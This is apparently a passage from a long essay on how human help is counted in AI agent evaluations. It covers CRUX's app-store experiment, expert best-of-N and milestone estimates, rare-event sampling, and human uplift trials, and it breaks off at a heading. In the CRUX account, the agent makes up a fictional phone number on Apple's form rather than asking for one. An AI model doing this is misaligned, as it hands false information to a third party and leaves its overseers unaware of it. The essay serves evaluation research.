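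The agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 was for development and submission. Nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had made a decision, because the team had set the agent to wake every five minutes instead of OpenClaw's usual 30. Partway through, the agent began, unprompted, to delegate these checks to subagents and keep shorter memory files, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

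People intervened five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's requirements or to faults in the set-up. Apple prevents software from clicking on sensitive dialogs, such as those for two-factor authentication, so a person had to handle them. A person also had to approve the app's release. Somebody restarted OpenClaw's daemon, a program that runs in the background, after it crashed. The team considered only one intervention avoidable, when the agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier.

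The agent made another mistake that didn't lead to an intervention. When Apple's form required a phone number, the agent invented one from a range set aside for fiction. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team found out only when it reviewed the logs. Kapoor and colleagues suspect that their instructions may have encouraged this by telling the agent that requests for help could count against it. If so, counting interventions discouraged a request the agent should have made. Asking for the number would have raised the total to six, even though the agent would have done the job better.

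### Who decides what is incidental

The CRUX team both helped the agent and decided which help counted against it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that classifying the daemon crash as an infrastructure fault was a judgement call. METR's guidelines would support that classification, because they treat all bugs as spurious. A crash is also easy to fix, since a short script can restart a program when it stops.

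But OpenClaw was the agent's scaffold, and therefore part of the agent. The crash is incidental if the question is what Opus 4.6 could do with reliable software around it, but it matters much more if the question is whether someone could leave this particular agent unattended for ten days. The cause of a crash can matter too. The CRUX agent had administrator rights on its virtual machine, so it could crash its own software by mistake. Restarting the software would then rescue the agent from its own error.

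Whether an obstacle is incidental depends entirely on the test. In one ARC Evals task from 2023, agents had to make sure that their scaffold would restart within five minutes if it stopped for any reason. An overseer who restarted the scaffold by hand during that task would have been doing the agent's work.

The lost login details are harder to classify. Kapoor and colleagues count this as a limitation of the agent but not as a gap in the ability they were testing. In their view, the agent could still handle authentication and had only lost track of something during a long run. METR's categories don't give a clear answer. METR lists trouble using earlier information as a real failure, which an evaluator should leave uncorrected in the final test. But the failure would be a tradeoff if the scaffold had dropped the details while shortening the agent's memory, and it starts to look spurious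 if a standard instruction about where to store passwords would prevent it on almost every task.

There is a good case for the strict reading. An agent needs to keep track of login details to see an app through a ten-day review, as in the earlier example of a week-long project. Kapoor and colleagues also count length among the features that define an open-world evaluation, so this one was arguably in part a test of the agent's memory over long periods.

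The kind of help matters as well. When the agent asked for help, a team member suggested using the details it already had and completing the two-factor check. On the scale of operator roles described earlier, this is closer to giving a hint than to clearing an obstacle. The agent didn't follow the suggestion exactly. It looked through its memory, found that a key for Apple's programming interface was still stored where it expected, and used it to resume checking the app's status without signing in. The agent found this solution itself, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' view that it had the necessary ability, but it had been stuck until someone pointed it back towards what it already had.

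The classification also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. The team notified Apple four weeks before publishing its results, because spammers might use agents to submit thousands of apps. For a spammer, the approvals that require a person could be a serious constraint. If every app needs a few minutes of human attention, a thousand apps would take several working days. If one login is enough for many submissions, the constraint almost disappears. But the same approvals are incidental if the evaluator wants to know whether an agent can handle Apple's forms.

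Evaluators can reduce these disagreements by stating in advance which ability they are testing, as Kapoor and colleagues recommend. They cite the compiler experiment, which impressed some readers because agents had worked productively on a large program for so long, while others complained that the compiler fell well short of professional standards. The two groups were judging different abilities, and the experiment hadn't specified which one it was meant to measure. Stating the ability in advance would also help an operator know which obstacles to leave alone.

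But it can't cover everything that might happen in a long run. In the CRUX group's later test of agents on AI research, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the researchers fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by 24 hours and asked for a clearer rewrite. Of these, only the bug fix is easy to call incidental.

### What a log can settle

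Kapoor and colleagues address the problem mainly by recommending that evaluators record when, why and how people step in, and publish the logs. Readers who disagree with a decision can then recount the interventions themselves. In CRUX #1, someone who blames the agent for the daemon crash would count two avoidable interventions instead of one. A stricter reader might decide that the agent failed when it lost the login details, and disregard what happened afterwards. Few evaluators provide enough information for this. Kapoor and colleagues found that almost every open-world evaluation they surveyed lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or a report of cost and capability together.

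A log shows what an operator did, but working out what would have happened without the help takes further analysis. The agent in CRUX #1 had already submitted its app when it lost the login details, and the operator's help let it keep monitoring the review. Apple's reviewers might well have approved the app without the agent watching, but the agent would still have needed a way to learn of the decision and respond to any rejection.

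Someone also has to read the log. *Transect* (2026), a paper on keeping long agent runs open to inspection, describes evaluations in which agents produce millions and sometimes billions of tokens. A final score doesn't show the strategies an agent abandoned or the mistakes it recovered from. Without the full log, it can be hard to tell whether the result reflects the intended ability or some feature of the set-up. As evaluations become longer and more frequent, they put a growing burden on the people who interpret them.

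Kapoor and colleagues accept that they and their software may miss important events in a long transcript. They recommend adding a second agent that watches the first and reports anything unusual during the run. This could prevent harm, but it would also give the operator more decisions to make. If a monitor had reported the invented phone number in time, the team would have had to choose between letting a false statement go to Apple and correcting the agent's mistake for it.

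Even with complete records, one success is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that solves a task only 5% of the time would still succeed on its first attempt in one case out of 20. Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting how often an agent succeeds for a given budget, or over many attempts, when the evaluator can afford it. They also warn against using open-world evaluations to rank models, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents. CRUX #1 also did not test how the agent would respond to a rejection, because Apple's reviewers raised no substantial objections.

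Repeating the experiment later wouldn't give a fair comparison. Apple may change its forms and security checks, which would give the operator different obstacles to clear. Examples and advice that an agent can look up also accumulate online. The CRUX team has released its logs so that other researchers can check its work, and a future agent with web access could find them and read how the first agent got its app approved.

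## The view that an expert may steer if the help is counted

An operator who clears only incidental obstacles can't intervene when the agent gets stuck on the task itself. The run fails, and the evaluator doesn't find out how the agent would have handled the later steps. Evaluators who hold the more permissive view would have an expert steer the agent past such points and then discount the result to account for the help.

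Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) proposed a way to count an expert's help in a paper on testing models for dangerous capabilities. In their method, expert best-of-N, the model proposes several next actions at every step and an expert picks one. A formula converts the picks into an estimate of how often the model would solve the task unassisted. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on tasks with known solve rates and found that its estimates were far too low.

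### Reaching rare successes

The case for steering is strongest when an agent almost never completes a task. An agent with a solve rate of 1 in 100,000 needs 100,000 runs on average to succeed once. Few evaluators can do that many runs, but such a rare success may still matter if the task is dangerous or if many copies of the agent will attempt it.

Suppose that such a task has five hard steps, that the agent gets each one right 10% of the time, and that everything else is trivial. If the model proposes 16 actions at each hard step, at least one will be right about 81% of the time. An expert who always recognises a right action would complete the task in about 36% of runs:

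unassisted: 0.1^5 = 0.00001

steered: (1 − 0.9^16)^5 ≈ 0.36

This kind of help is also easier to measure than a hint because the expert chooses from a numbered list and the evaluator can record each choice exactly.

Højmark and colleagues agree that the method can uncover rare behaviour, and that it works on tasks that don't divide neatly into stages. Their main practical objection is how much of the expert's time it takes. In a run of 30 steps with 16 options each, the expert may have to read up to 480 proposed actions.

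### From picks to a solve rate

Every step of a run follows the same procedure:

1. The model generates N possible next actions.
2. The software sorts them by the probability the model gives to each complete sequence of tokens, with the most probable first.
3. The expert reads down the list and takes the first action that they believe will make progress.
4. The evaluator records the position of that action, i, and the agent carries it out.

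Picking option i adds log2(i(i + 1)) bits to the total. The estimated solve rate is 2 to the power of minus that total, so each pick multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

| Option picked | Cost in bits | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Multiplies it by 1/2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | Multiplies it by 1/6 |
| 3 | 3.6 | Multiplies it by 1/12 |
| 8 | 6.2 | Multiplies it by 1/72 |
| 16 | 8.1 | Multiplies it by 1/272 |

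If the expert picks options 1, 3 and 2 in a three-step task, the total is about 7.2 bits and the estimated solve rate is 1 in 144:

log2(2) + log2(12) + log2(6) ≈ 1 + 3.58 + 2.58 ≈ 7.17

2^(−7.17) = 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144

The formula for counting help comes from information theory. If two people agree beforehand how likely each item on a list is, one can use a message of about −log2(probability) bits to tell the other which item to take. Phuong and colleagues gave option i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list, and they fall as i rises, so picking an option further down the list counts as more help. They fall fairly slowly. Picking option 16 counts as about 8 bits of help, but it would count as 16 bits if the probability halved with each option.

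### Milestones

Phuong and colleagues used expert best-of-N as a fallback. They first ran the agent on the whole task several times. If it never succeeded, they divided the task into milestones, intermediate results that the agent must reach in a fixed order. They brought in the expert only when the agent made no progress on a milestone.

The milestone method multiplies the chances of passing each stage:

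P(task) = P(M1) × P(M2 | M1) × … × P(Mn | Mn−1)

Here P(M2 | M1) is the agent's chance of reaching the second milestone once it has reached the first. To measure it, the evaluator starts the agent from the first milestone, using either a solution that a person wrote or a run in which the agent got that far itself.

Take a task with three milestones, each with a 10% chance of success, so that the solve rate is 0.1%. An evaluator who runs the whole task 100 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no success at all. An evaluator who runs each milestone 100 times can expect about ten successes at each, and since each of these runs covers only part of the task, the total cost is similar. For N runs, the variance of each estimate, divided by the square of the true solve rate p, is:

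whole task: (1/p − 1) / N

milestones: approximately [(1/p1 − 1) + (1/p2 − 1) + (1/p3 − 1)] / N

In the example, the typical error falls from about three times the true solve rate to about half of it. Højmark and colleagues prove that milestones never increase the variance if the agent can finish the task only by passing every milestone in order. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the exact formula gives the same result.

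### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues checked both methods on ten tasks that agents completed often enough for the true solve rate to be measured. Several came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and most involved running code or solving mathematical and logical puzzles. GPT-4o attempted six, and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted four.

For each task, the researchers ran the agent 100 times without help, 100 times from the start of each milestone, and three times with an expert choosing from 16 options per step. They graded the unassisted runs in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer at every milestone in the right order, while outcome grading required only the right final answer. The table shows seven of the tasks.

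| Task | Solve rate, outcome grading | Solve rate, strict grading | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it and change it again | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| Work out how long a marathon runner would take to cover the distance to the Moon | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.176 | 0.000 |
| Debug a program and use its output | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.364 | 0.050 |
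| Write three scripts about the Collatz sequence | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.666 | 0.138 |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.392 | 0.004 |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.556 | 0.002 |
| Submit 1, then keep doubling it, for eight submissions | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.952 | 0.004 |

The milestone method worked well under strict grading, where the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks. Under outcome grading it fell outside for seven, and the estimates were too low. Agents sometimes reached the right answer without passing the chosen milestones in order, for example by finding a shortcut or doing two parts of the task in reverse order. Højmark and colleagues had picked highly sequential tasks, which favoured the method. They expect larger errors on work such as debugging a big program, where an agent could sensibly fix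 any of several faults first.

The one failure under strict grading, on the task of changing a program twice, shows how much the starting point matters. Only seven of the agent's 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their poor code made the next stage harder for every run that started from it. When the researchers replaced this code with a solution written by a person, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%, compared with a true rate of 1%.

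Expert best-of-N underestimated the agent's success rate on every task and ranked the tasks poorly. The agent solved the freon task 91% of the time and the program-changing task 3% of the time, but the freon task received the lower estimate. Across all ten tasks, the rank correlation between the estimates and the true rates is about 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

On the doubling task, the agent hardly needed help, and the expert could take the first option at each of the eight steps. Those eight picks still count as eight bits of help, which gives an estimated success rate of 2^(−8), or about 0.004. Hard tasks contain easy steps too, and each of those also adds at least one bit. A defender of the method could object that the tasks in this test were too easy for a fair test, since Phuong and colleagues brought in an expert only when the agent had failed without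 one, whereas the agents here solved between 3% and 96% of their attempts. Three steered runs per task are also few. But neither objection explains the result for the doubling task.

### Why the estimates were too low

The formula gives the probability that someone picking blindly, taking option i with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), would make exactly the expert's picks. In the doubling task, nearly every option on the list was correct, so other picks would have worked just as well, but the formula doesn't count them. It leaves out more of these alternatives as the task gets longer, and its estimate for a task with k steps can never exceed 2^(−k), which is about one in a billion for 30 steps.

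Højmark and colleagues explain the error by comparing the method with importance sampling, a standard way to estimate rare events. A statistician samples from an altered distribution in which the event is common, then gives each sample a weight that corrects for the change:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is the original probability of outcome x and q(x) is its probability in the altered distribution. If the altered distribution makes an outcome ten times as likely, each occurrence counts as a tenth, so the estimate is correct on average.

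An expert who picks among the model's proposals also changes the distribution of its actions. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of taking an action that makes progress at some step, and the expert always selects such an action. This raises the chance of progress from 0.9 to 1, so the correct weight is 0.9, but expert best-of-N gives at most 0.5. Over eight such steps, the correct estimate would be 0.9^8, or 43%, while expert best-of-N would give at most 0.4%.

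The evaluator can't substitute the correct weight, because nobody knows q(x). It depends on which action a particular expert would accept from each list the model might produce. If a coin toss decided when the expert steps in, the evaluator would know part of q(x), but not the part that depends on the expert's judgement.

In principle, the formula can also give an estimate that is too high. Suppose the model produces a useful command only 1% of the time but always words it identically, while it words its mistakes in thousands of different ways. The useful command would then be the most probable single sequence, so the software would put it first whenever it appeared. The expert's choice would count as one bit of help, so the formula would treat a step the model gets right 1% of the time as one it gets right half the time. The command would appear in only about 15% of lists of 16, but its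 absence from the others wouldn't have lowered the estimate. Højmark and colleagues left failed runs out of their averages because a solve rate of zero corresponds to infinitely many bits. None of their ten tasks showed this kind of error, but a task with much rarer successes might.

### Why no general conversion exists

Højmark and colleagues argue that no formula for turning bits into a solve rate could work for every task.

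An easy task might require two bits of help and have a solve rate of 90%, while a hard one requires ten bits and has a solve rate of 0.1%. Suppose the easy task had eight more trivial steps at the end, such as printing "hello world". Each step would add at least one bit, even if the expert took the first option, but the agent would almost never fail it. The easy task would then also require ten bits, and its solve rate would still be about 90%. A formula that calculates the solve rate from the number of bits would have to give both 90% and 0.1% for ten bits.

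Changing the probabilities assigned to the options doesn't remove the problem. As long as any other option has some probability, the first has less than 1, and picking it adds to the help counted. If the first option had a probability of 0.9, each trivial step would add about 0.15 bits, and the argument would still hold with more steps.

The argument rules out converting the total alone into an estimate. An evaluator who also knew the number of steps could subtract one bit for each, which would raise the estimate for the doubling task from 0.004 to 1. But the result would still depend on the chosen action's position in the list, and when that action is listed first, the evaluator can't tell whether one of the 16 options was useful or all of them were.

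The researchers tried another method on the same tasks that uses this information. At each step, the expert counts how many of the proposals would make progress instead of recording a position, and the evaluator multiplies the shares of useful proposals across the steps. Each share would estimate the correct importance-sampling weight if the expert then picked one of the useful proposals at random, but in the trial the expert continued with the best one.

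This method gave 0.98 for the doubling task and 0.65 for the Collatz task, both fairly close to the true rates. For the freon task it gave 0.24 against a true rate of 0.91, still a large error but much smaller than before. Such estimates may be too low because the calculation treats every useless action as fatal, while a real agent can often recover from one. The method also takes more of the expert's time, because the expert has to judge every proposal instead of stopping at the first good one.

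### What a steered run still shows

A steered run is informative even without a solve rate. If the expert gets the agent to the end of the task, the model must have proposed every action on a successful path. Anyone who could choose among the model's proposed actions as well as the expert could use the model in the same way.

The list of picks is more useful than the total. Picks of 1, 1, 1, 12 and 1 total about 11.3 bits, and so do picks of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The first run has a single bottleneck, which a better prompt or tool might remove. In the second, the model ranked a useful action just below a useless one at almost every step, which suggests a more general weakness in judgement.

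A step where the expert finds nothing useful is harder to interpret. If none of 16 proposals would make progress, the model's chance of proposing a useful action could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence. So the evaluator can't conclude that the model lacks the ability, but does know to sample this step more.

Bits may also help to compare models on a fixed set of tasks, because the trivial steps are then the same for every model. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of openly available models, lists both bits and milestones for ten tests of self-proliferation, an ability much like the autonomous replication that ARC Evals tested.

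| Model | Tasks completed without help | Milestones passed | Expert bits to solve all ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

Bits and milestones both rank the three models in the same order, while the number of whole tasks completed doesn't distinguish them. Agreement on only three models is weak evidence, though. The bits can't be meaningfully converted to a solve rate, because the best model needed about 1,100 bits per task, which would give a rate of roughly 10^(−333).

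Google DeepMind continued to recommend milestones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites them as an example of how to measure gradual improvement instead of only pass or fail. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a later model report, describes a simpler rule for some of its agent challenges, which count as solved if the agent succeeds at least once. The strongest model gets 30 to 50 attempts. An agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts would pass 26% to 39% of the time, so the rule would often miss the rare successes that expert best-of-N was designed to find.

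### When the agent fails every milestone

Evaluators who don't use the bits usually report an upper limit on the solve rate of an agent that fails every milestone. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, "Implement paper", two Gemini models failed all ten of their unguided attempts at each of four milestones. From these failures, the researchers calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 for the chance of completing the task in one trial.

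A determined user would make more than one attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts at individual milestones an agent could make while its chance of finishing the task stayed below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The limit was 185 attempts if every failure sent the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent kept each milestone it had passed.

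Both limits assume that an agent placed at a prepared starting point is at least as likely to succeed as one that got there by itself. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the evaluation doesn't test this assumption. It could fail if passing both milestones of a task depended only on one piece of knowledge, which the agent recalled in 10% of runs. If each milestone were tested on its own, from a prepared starting point, the agent would pass each one 10% of the time, and multiplying the two rates would give an estimated solve rate of 1%. In a full run, the agent would pass both or neither, so its true solve rate would be 10%.

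### Other ways to estimate rare successes

Højmark and colleagues suggested adapting methods that scientists already use to estimate rare events. Researchers have since applied several of these to language models, but the studies described here tested text generation or next-word prediction, not agents that use tools.

One of the methods they named was weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) adapted for text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. The algorithm keeps a fixed number of unfinished responses, each weighted by its share of the total probability. At intervals it sorts them into groups by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It copies responses from promising groups, drops some from crowded ones and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The model then continues every response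 as it normally would.

The estimate is correct on average even if the algorithm sorts the responses badly, although bad sorting makes it less precise. Liu and colleagues tried the method on a story opening that a small model continued in a toxic way about once in 80,000 attempts. The best version needed about half as many samples as ordinary sampling for the same precision. A version that sorted the responses only by how toxic they already were needed more samples than ordinary sampling.

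This property could make expert steering workable. If an expert sorted an agent's unfinished runs into more and less promising groups, bad judgement would waste runs without biasing the estimate, and there would be no help to discount. But the story experiment used 14,336 samples for each estimate, far more than an expert could read, so the expert would have to work with many fewer samples or train a program to do the sorting.

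Importance sampling with the correct weight is also possible when a second model takes the expert's place. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) used an altered copy of a model that produced the rare output more often. Both versions give a probability to every response, so the researchers could calculate the weight, p(x)/q(x), exactly. They tested the method on two small models and more than 300 events, some with a probability of about one in a billion. In the setting easiest to verify, for events rarer than one in ten million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

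Long agent runs would make these weights unstable. The weight for a response is the product of the weights for all its tokens, so small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differed by just 1% in the same direction on each of 1,000 tokens, the weight would differ from 1 by a factor of about 21,000. Agents often produce far more tokens than that, and a few runs with enormous weights could then determine the estimate.

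Other researchers have refined the idea behind milestones. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) broke a rare event into a series of likelier steps, which their algorithm set during the calculation instead of following a fixed list. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method that doesn't need access to a model's internal workings, but it searches over prompts rather than the actions a model might take.

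Parulekar and Liu also found that the best estimator depends on which errors matter most. On very small models, their method usually did better than the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the alternative could do better because it tended to overestimate. Underestimates are usually the worse error when checking for dangerous abilities, and expert best-of-N underestimated on all ten tasks.

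Weighted ensembles and milestones both require the evaluator to restart an agent from the middle of a run. This is straightforward when all the agent's work is inside a virtual machine, which the evaluator can copy, but much harder when part of the task happens outside it. For example, the evaluator can't copy an app review that is already under way at Apple.

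## The view that the person and the model should be measured together

Some researchers think evaluations should measure what a person and a model achieve together, and should not try to separate their contributions as expert best-of-N does. They argue that most people who use a model work alongside it, and that the combined result is what matters to an employer or a victim. They let people use the model as they like and measure the result.

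### Usefulness and misuse

In *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue, partly for economic reasons, for centaur evaluations, in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. Developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so in their view testing models alone encourages developers to build replacements for workers. "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily," Haupt says on the project's website. Haupt and Brynjolfsson also expect joint tests to be harder and more realistic than many existing ones, and to show directly whether people find a model helpful and can understand its answers. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues make a similar case in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) and think the practical difficulties can be overcome.

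This argument is mostly about which models developers should build. An evaluator could reject it and still want to measure people and models together.

The project's website, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, explains how such a test works. The evaluator specifies who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The score also depends on the resources used:

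Y = f(K, L)

Here Y is the team's performance, K is the budget of tokens or computing power, and L is the number of minutes the person spends. Suppose a person working alone for an hour scores 40 points, the model alone scores 50, and together they score 70. The model adds 30 points to the person's score, and the person adds 20 to the model's. If ten more minutes of the person's time raised the joint score to 72, each extra minute would add an average of 0.2 points. Minutes are easier to interpret than bits of expert help, although this measure counts an expert's hour the same as a beginner's.

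The lab says its own centaur evaluations are still in preparation. *CentaurBench* tests part of the idea without people. An assistant model writes advice for a weaker model, which does the task, and the assistant also does each task alone. On five of seven work tasks, the model that did the task best was not the one that gave the best help. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any assistant. These results support Haupt and Brynjolfsson's concern that ordinary benchmarks can favour a model that is not the best helper. But a weak model may follow bad advice that a person would ignore, and the Stanford team notes that no widely trusted simulation of human users exists yet.

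The other motive is concern about misuse. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that safety researchers should measure harmful capability uplift, the increase in a user's ability to cause harm with an advanced model beyond what conventional tools already allow. They consider red teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful output, insufficient because it stops at the output and doesn't test whether a user could act on it or could have found the same information with a search engine. Some developers have already committed to this kind of comparison. OpenAI, for example, has promised to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats (roughly, help they wouldn't otherwise have had).

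### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

In an uplift trial with enough people, random assignment makes the group with the model and the control group without it similar in skill and motivation, so a large difference in their results is probably due to the model. If p1 is the success rate with the model and p0 is the control group's success rate, there are two ways to express the uplift:

difference = p1 − p0

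ratio: U = p1 / p0

If using a model raises people's success rate from 1% to 2% on one task and from 40% to 80% on another, the ratio is 2 for both tasks, but the differences are 1 and 40 percentage points. If 1,000 people attempted each task, the model would add 10 successes on the first and 400 on the second.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio, partly because it has no units and so lets researchers compare tasks with different kinds of scores. This works for success rates, but not for every score. Suppose graders rate people's plans from 1 to 5, and the average is 2 in the control group and 4 with the model, giving a ratio of 2. If the graders had used a scale from 0 to 4, the same plans would have averaged 1 and 3, giving a ratio of 3.

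The ratio becomes infinite if nobody in the control group succeeds. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model has made a previously impossible task possible, and they would give such a model the highest level of scrutiny. In a small trial, however, it can easily happen by chance. If the true success rate were 3% with or without the model, a trial with 25 people in each group would have about a 25% chance of showing infinite uplift:

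P(no success in the control group) × P(at least one with the model) = 0.97^25 × (1 − 0.97^25) ≈ 0.47 × 0.53 ≈ 0.25

### What the control group may use

Vaccaro and colleagues would give the control group search engines, documentation and the other tools people normally have, because without them the model would look more useful than it is. They also recommend testing the model alone, to find out whether people contributed anything or just passed on its answers. The model's score alone also makes it possible to calculate the synergy ratio, which is the joint score divided by the better of the two separate scores. In the centaur example the ratio would be 70/50, or 1.4. A ratio below 1 would mean that the person and the model did worse together than the better of them did alone.

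Conventional tools are becoming harder to define because many search engines now show answers written by AI. One of the trials described below blocked these answers, while the other allowed search engines. Evaluators must also decide whether the control group may use older AI models. Suppose that novices complete a task 10% of the time with the internet alone, 18% with an existing public model and 20% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 2 compared with the internet alone, but only 1.1 compared with the public model. A company deciding whether to release the new model could reasonably care more about the second comparison, while a government asking how much AI has raised the overall risk would need the first. Researchers have mostly made the first comparison. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) notes that randomised field experiments on programmers compare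 having AI with not having it, not one model with another.

### How many people a trial needs

Small trials can miss even a large effect. Suppose that an evaluator wants to detect a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. The usual standards are 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

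n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p0(1 − p0) + p1(1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 196

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The trial would need about 200 people in each group, or 400 in all. To detect the rise from 18% to 20% in the example of the two models, it would need about 6,000 in each group.

Vaccaro and colleagues think 80% power is too low for safety research, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend at least 95%, which raises the number of people needed per group from about 200 to 325. They would keep studies to a manageable size by designing them to detect the smallest uplift that would cause concern, such as a fivefold increase. How much this helps depends on the control group's success rate. Detecting a rise from 10% to 50% with 95% power takes about 28 people per group, but a rise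 from 1% to 5% takes about 470.

Earlier safety trials were much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list two by Anthropic, with 8 and 10 people per condition, and one by OpenAI, with 25. Some of these trials scored people's answers instead of counting successes, which can require fewer participants. Even so, groups of this size could detect only large effects.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked by themselves in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant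 completed the three core tasks.

The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, videos and textbooks, and could read online forums but not post on them. The researchers blocked email, chat and AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other 77 people had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the random assignment. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

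| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome. The ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with both a large reduction in success and a large increase. On cell culture, the model group did better, but the difference fell just short of significance among all participants and was significant among those who attended regularly. The model group also finished the task about six days earlier on average.

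Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. These results suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the combined analysis after the trial, and the interval is also consistent with no benefit.

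Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which called for about 75 people per group. The tasks proved much harder, and given the control group's actual results, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the formula above, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would have required about 320 people per group.

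For cases like this, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, a test of whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter. If the threshold for concern were a fivefold increase in completing the core tasks, this trial would give some reassurance about these models with these users, because the whole interval lies below 5. It would give no reassurance if the threshold were a doubling.

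### Experienced developers at work

METR's best-known trial tested the economic side of the question. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who maintained large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and METR randomly assigned each to be done with or without AI. METR paid them $150 an hour.

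On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they couldn't use generative AI but could still use search engines.

Assigning tasks instead of people meant that each developer worked under both conditions. Differences in skill between developers therefore mattered less, and a trial with only 16 people could still produce a usable estimate. Becker and colleagues measured the change in working time:

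S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Developers took an estimated 19% longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks on which AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers had made before the assignment. Becker and colleagues used these forecasts to adjust the estimate.

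Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. These errors are a strong argument for running trials, because asking users would have suggested that AI saved time when it actually slowed them down.

Becker and colleagues looked for explanations for the slowdown in screen recordings, interviews and comparisons within the data. The developers knew their projects so well that the AI had little to add, and the projects were large and had high standards. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Lack of practice is a less convincing explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed about as much as the others, who showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it.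 These comparisons involve too few people to rule out lack of practice as a cause. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or to developers working on unfamiliar code.

### When people won't work without AI

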